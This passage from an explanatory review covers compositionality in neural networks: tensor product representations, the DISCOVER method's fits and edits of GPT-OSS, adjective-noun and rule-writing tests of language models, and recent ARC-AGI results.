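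Simon and colleagues list compositionality among the core assumptions of interpretability research. Researchers who assume that a network consists of separate parts may find parts that it doesn't use, so Lepori and colleagues also searched networks with random weights. Researchers also usually can't retrain a large model to find out which training data gave it an ability.

| Question | Simple systems | Large models studied directly |
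|---|---|---|
| Was this combination missing from training? | We can check | We usually don't know, unless we invent the components |
| Does the system handle every combination? | We can often test them all | We can test only a sample |
| Which training conditions lead to composition? | We can retrain and compare | Retraining is usually too expensive |
| Can we prove how the system will respond? | In some cases | Not with current theory |
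| What mechanism does a large model use? | We can form a hypothesis | We can test it by intervening |
| Which components matter in natural language? | The designer has to guess | We may discover them, if the tools' assumptions hold |

The two strategies can also help each other, and simple systems needn't always come first. For example, interpretability researchers found induction heads in trained networks before theorists built solvable models of how such heads form. Simon and colleagues hope for more exchanges like this, with their own field as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology.

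Results from small systems can also hold in large ones. Allen-Zhu used small models to predict which network designs would work best, then trained 64 larger models to check. Most of the predictions held. Allen-Zhu couldn't confirm one prediction, that transformers would learn to follow chains of links faster than a rival family of networks, because hardly any of the larger models had learned to connect even two facts.

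## Do findings from small networks hold in large language models?

The case for studying simple systems first assumes that the mechanisms in small networks also matter in large ones. A result can carry over only in part. For example, image networks roughly added up values but didn't follow the kernel theory's numerical predictions. The clearest test is to apply the same method to both small and large networks.

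In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky began with networks that reverse short lists of letters and ended with language models of up to 27 billion parameters. They hypothesized that all these networks learn, without anyone designing it in, the kind of representation that Smolensky proposed in 1990.

### Roles and fillers

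Adding up one vector per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. Smolensky's tensor product representation avoids this by pairing each word, called a filler, with a role such as subject, verb or object.

Every filler and every role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors is a grid of each number in one multiplied by each number in the other. For example, leaving out the verb, let the filler "cats" be (1, 3), the filler "dogs" be (2, 1), the role subject be (1, 0) and the role object be (0, 1).

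| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| "Cats" with its role | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 3) |
| "Dogs" with its role | (0, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 0) |
| Sum of the two grids | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 3) |

Each pair of brackets in the last three rows is one row of a grid. In the final sums, the first column is the subject's vector and the second is the object's. With less convenient role vectors, each word would be spread over the whole grid, but we could still recover it by unbinding, which means multiplying the grid by a vector chosen to pick out one role (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, 2026). Unbinding recovers the word exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

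McCoy and colleagues use the formula

representation = W(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is a filler, *r*ᵢ is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the right length, stretching and rotating it along the way, and *b* is a constant vector. Someone looking at the resulting numbers would see no pattern in them, but the structure is still there.

The formula is quite restrictive. If each letter's role is its position from the left, the vectors for different lists must satisfy equations such as

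QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ,

because replacing Q with V in first place always changes the vector by the same amount. We used the same reasoning to find the price of a red square. Nothing about the design of an ordinary network guarantees that its vectors will satisfy these equations.

### Small networks that rearrange letters

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. It has three steps:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles, such as letters and their positions in a list.
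2. A computer finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and *b* that bring the formula closest to the vectors of a trained network.
3. The researchers give the formula's vectors to the part of the network that produces the output, in place of the network's own, and count how often the whole output is correct.

Tree reconstruction error also compares a network's vectors with approximations built from components, but it measures only the distance between them. The third step of DISCOVER tests whether the remaining differences affect what the network does.

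The first test used ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When the role of a letter was its position counted from both ends of the list, the output was correct at least 99.98% of the time in every network. Counting only from the right worked almost as well, which makes sense because a reversed list starts with the last letter. Counting only from the left worked poorly, as did giving every letter the same role.

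McCoy and colleagues then combined four network designs with three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating between letters from its start and end. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 pairings and 97.3% in the other. The number of roles doesn't explain this success, because defining a letter's role by the letters immediately before and after it gave 729 roles instead of 21 but lower accuracy in every pairing.

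The networks also seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to alphabetize letters, a task where the original order is irrelevant, giving every letter the same role worked reasonably well.

### Seven language models

A language model produces a separate vector for each word at each layer, so it isn't obvious which vector represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop's vector, because the model has read the whole sentence by then. They trained another network to reconstruct a sentence from that vector alone, and then gave this network the formula's version instead. They did this for seven models with public weights, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

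For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect with either the model's own vectors or the formula's. For lists of three to five nouns, accuracy was usually above 85% with the model's vectors and about the same with the formula's.

For sentences with more varied grammar, the formula's vectors often worked better than the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% with the real vectors to 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors follow the formula imperfectly and that fitting the formula removes the noise. This explanation is reasonable because the reconstructing network was trained only on real vectors, so it must have learned the structure from them.

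But this test doesn't show that a language model uses the structure itself, since a different network did the reconstruction. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, with six tasks from four domains:

| Domain | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Evaluate an expression | 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Logic | Choose a valid conclusion | No polite agents are painters, and all gamblers are painters |
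| Computer code | Predict a program's output | Add "Q" to the start of a list |
| Language | Make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |

They replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers for everything in the prompt except the fixed instructions, so GPT-OSS had to answer using only the formula's vectors for the problem. Its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks. The largest average drop was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

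The best roles were more complicated than those for lists of letters. Each word's vector had to contain that word and all the earlier ones, so each role had to specify two positions. For example, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the vector for the object noun". The passive task needed 1,130 roles and the code task 3,771. With so many roles to adjust, a good fit is less impressive than it was for small networks. However, on the logic task the best set had fewer roles than the main alternative (1,772 versus 1,956).

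### Editing a representation

If a representation is a sum of role-filler pairs, we should be able to subtract one pair and add another. In the expression −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "3" in its role and added the vector for "8" in that role. This should have changed GPT-OSS's output from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

They could also change a word's role. When the input was "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

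A possible objection is that such an edit only changes a word's place in the sequence, without affecting the grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, they moved "popular" to the librarian, from fifth to eighth place. But the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the other. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. If only the place in the sequence mattered, each edit would have worked on both.

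The results were less clear for some sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. Overall, GPT-OSS seems to rely on grammatical structure in these tasks, with some influence from word order.

This is strong causal evidence that the model's answers depend on the structure the formula describes. It also helps locate that structure. Editing a word's own vector was almost enough to replace the word, but moving it to a new role also required editing the vectors of other words. A small network that packs a whole list into one vector couldn't have shown this difference.

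### Pairs missing from the fit

DISCOVER can fit a network well even if the network has no systematic way of combining roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building networks in which every pairing of a letter and a position had its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted these networks well when it had been trained on every pair, but it failed completely on pairs it hadn't been trained on.

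They therefore repeated the fits for the trained networks while holding back some pairs. For example, the letter C might never appear in third place. If a network stores each pair separately, the formula can still place the other letters, but it can only arrange the letters in the *n* missing pairs by chance. There are *n*! arrangements, so the best possible accuracy is 1/*n*!, which is 50% for two pairs and less than 1% for five.

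In 11 of the 12 small-network pairings, accuracy was well above this baseline when several pairs were missing. It was also well above the baseline for the seven language models. In three models used to tune the method, accuracy was 86–90% with five pairs missing.

With two missing pairs, GPT-OSS scored 100% on code and all three language tasks, 94% on logic, and 43% on arithmetic. These figures also come from tuning, so they may be slightly too high, but separate tests showed the same pattern. The low arithmetic score means that the good fit and successful edits in arithmetic aren't enough to show systematic combination. GPT-OSS may store each number in each position separately, but noise could also explain the score.

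The results depended heavily on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to encourage the formula to use fewer dimensions. Without it, the three language models scored 0%. The penalty probably works by making it harder for the formula to learn each pair separately.

### Compositional representations without compositional generalisation

The researchers left out these pairs only when fitting the formula. The pairs may have been in the networks' training data, so the results don't show how a network handles combinations it wasn't trained on. Many networks handle such combinations badly, including those that failed on the hedgehog sentences in COGS.

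McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns a vector for each word. Taking its vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in its training text, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the right place.

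This is a thought experiment, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in more complex networks. It fits Uselis and colleagues' finding that image networks trained from scratch developed mostly additive representations only after training had covered most of the combinations. Another possibility is that the network represents the new combination correctly but a later stage fails to use it.

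An experiment on small networks could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could leave a pair out of a network's training, use the formula to predict its vector, and feed that vector to the later stage. If the output became correct, the representation would be at fault. If it was still wrong, the later stage would be the more likely cause.

### What DISCOVER leaves open

Researchers have to supply the roles, which they can do for arithmetic or simple sentences, but nobody has a complete list of roles for ordinary text. An earlier version of the method searched for roles automatically, and McCoy and colleagues expect broader applications to need something similar.

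A successful fit also doesn't identify the exact roles a network uses. If a network counts positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends will fit it just as well. The method doesn't show how the network computes its vectors either, and the network probably doesn't calculate tensor products to do so. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a feather's structure without explaining how feathers grow.

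Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg found similar structure with a different method in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). They studied OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. They treated the squares as roles and the colours of the pieces as fillers, and could recover the state of the board from the network's activity. Their method reads information out of a representation, while DISCOVER is designed to rebuild the whole thing.

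McCoy and colleagues argue that their results favour a position between the two sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. Part of their evidence is that edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly, so the success rate doesn't measure how symbolic the model is. A more persuasive piece of evidence is that the formula's vectors for full stops worked better than the real ones.

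### Adjectives and nouns

Representation and behaviour seemed to come apart in another study of language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 models from four older families on three tasks:

- **AddOne.** Does adding an adjective preserve an inference? "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
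- **PLANE.** Does the adjective carry over to a broader category? A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- **CompComb.** Is the compound a kind of the thing it names? A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

They also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers to AddOne and PLANE from the models' internal activity, and compared word vectors for CompComb. These internal measures were consistently above chance and changed little between versions of a model, while task scores varied widely. The table shows AddOne scores, out of 100, before and after instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions).

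| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 18.01 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 75.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 20.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 29.61 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that models develop compositional representations but don't reliably use them. However, some of the changes may have a simpler explanation, which is that models gave the same answer to every question. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which is what a model would get this way if its answer were right about 85% of the time. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would get this way if half the correct answers were "yes".

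Instruction tuning may therefore have mainly changed which answer a model tended to give. If so, the high scores before tuning weren't evidence of composition either.

The internal evidence is also weaker than the evidence from McCoy and colleagues' edits. A classifier might do well just by learning that certain adjectives, such as "alleged", tend to block an inference. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information the classifiers found.

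### Correct answers without the rule

With pretrained language models, as with the vision models discussed earlier, we often can't tell whether a combination is new to the model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoided this problem by showing a model every combination and asking it to write a program that captured the rule.

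Each input was a string of four letters, and each output was a four-by-four grid of symbols. Each letter had two options, which gave 16 strings, and controlled four squares of the grid. The score adapts Elmoznino and colleagues' compression measure. A program that describes each letter's effect separately needs a table with 40 entries and scores 100, while one that lists all 16 strings with their grids needs 320 entries and scores 0.

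OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.69 when each letter controlled a row, 27.31 when each controlled a column, and 0.67 when each controlled four random squares. The rule was equally compositional in all three cases. Even with random squares, its programs got almost every grid right, but only by listing nearly everything. Difficulty with programming probably didn't cause the low scores, because the four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when given the rule in words.

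In another test, models saw eight of the 16 examples and had to produce the grids for new strings. Their accuracy wasn't significantly correlated with the quality of the rules they wrote. For example, when each letter controlled a two-by-two block, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.67% of the new grids right but scored only 1.90 for its rules. It may still have had the rule without being able to state it, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may write better rules.

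A model can also succeed on a new combination because the combination gives the same result as one the model has already learned. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Suppose one sequence keeps only the vowels and then finds the most common letter, while another does these steps in reverse. If the most common letter is a vowel, both sequences give the same answer. A network that has learned one sequence can then give the right answer for the other without combining the functions.

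The accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to almost zero when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. Many earlier positive results for such networks may therefore be due to the choice of test.

Pruthi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in larger pretrained models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 8B. Adding equivalent sequences to the training data significantly improved how well the models predicted the output of programs in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. This is a good example of a small-network finding that helps explain a larger model's score.

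Whether a model writes out its steps also affects how well it generalizes. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained models on operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. One operation appeared in training only by itself. Models that wrote out each step could still use it in sequences of nine steps, while models that went straight to the answer did poorly.

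Writing out the steps turns one difficult combination into a series of familiar operations, so the model does part of the composition in the text. But Pruthi and colleagues found that even models trained on intermediate steps did worse when functions appeared in new positions or next to new neighbours.

The type of training also affects how well models handle unseen combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared training a model to imitate correct outputs with rewarding it for correct final answers. Imitation led models to rely too much on common combinations, while rewards improved performance on unseen combinations, especially complex ones.

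### Do today's largest models compose like people?

Two 2025 papers mentioned earlier came to opposite conclusions. Griffiths, McCoy and colleagues argued that modern networks are about as compositional as people. They pointed out that language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. But they acknowledged a remaining gap, because misspellings and unusual capitalisation could still change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

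Woydt and colleagues concluded that neural networks still don't compose systematically, based mainly on their tests of Lake and Baroni's small network. They found that 179 of its 200 validation tasks used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training with different labels, so memorisation might explain many of its successes. This is a good criticism of that experiment, but we can infer little from it about much larger models.

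Large models have since improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Griffiths and colleagues had named such puzzles as suitable for comparing people and networks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without special training solved each puzzle in the set.

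In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

This improvement makes it hard to argue that neural networks can't work out and apply new rules. It supports Griffiths and colleagues' claim about behaviour more than Woydt and colleagues' general conclusion. But Woydt and colleagues also argued that networks need to check and correct the rules they infer, and cited reinforcement learning in reasoning models as important progress towards this. The improvement is consistent with this argument. Their standard also depends on the kinds of errors a model makes, which an overall score doesn't reveal.

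A model's score on a task does not show how the model solved it. A model could reach the same answer to a grid puzzle by representing the components separately, by recognising a similar puzzle, or by writing down possible rules and testing them one at a time.

The score may also depend on the setup in which the model is tested. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% on a newer set of game-like tasks when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models" by describing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them.

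These rules are evidence that the model uses symbols in its written work. They don't show whether its internal vectors have the structure that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS, just as a mathematician's notes don't show how the mathematician's neurons represent numbers. To find out, researchers would need to examine and edit the model's internal activity, which outsiders can generally do only with open models. For now, the best evidence about mechanisms comes from models much weaker than those with the highest scores.
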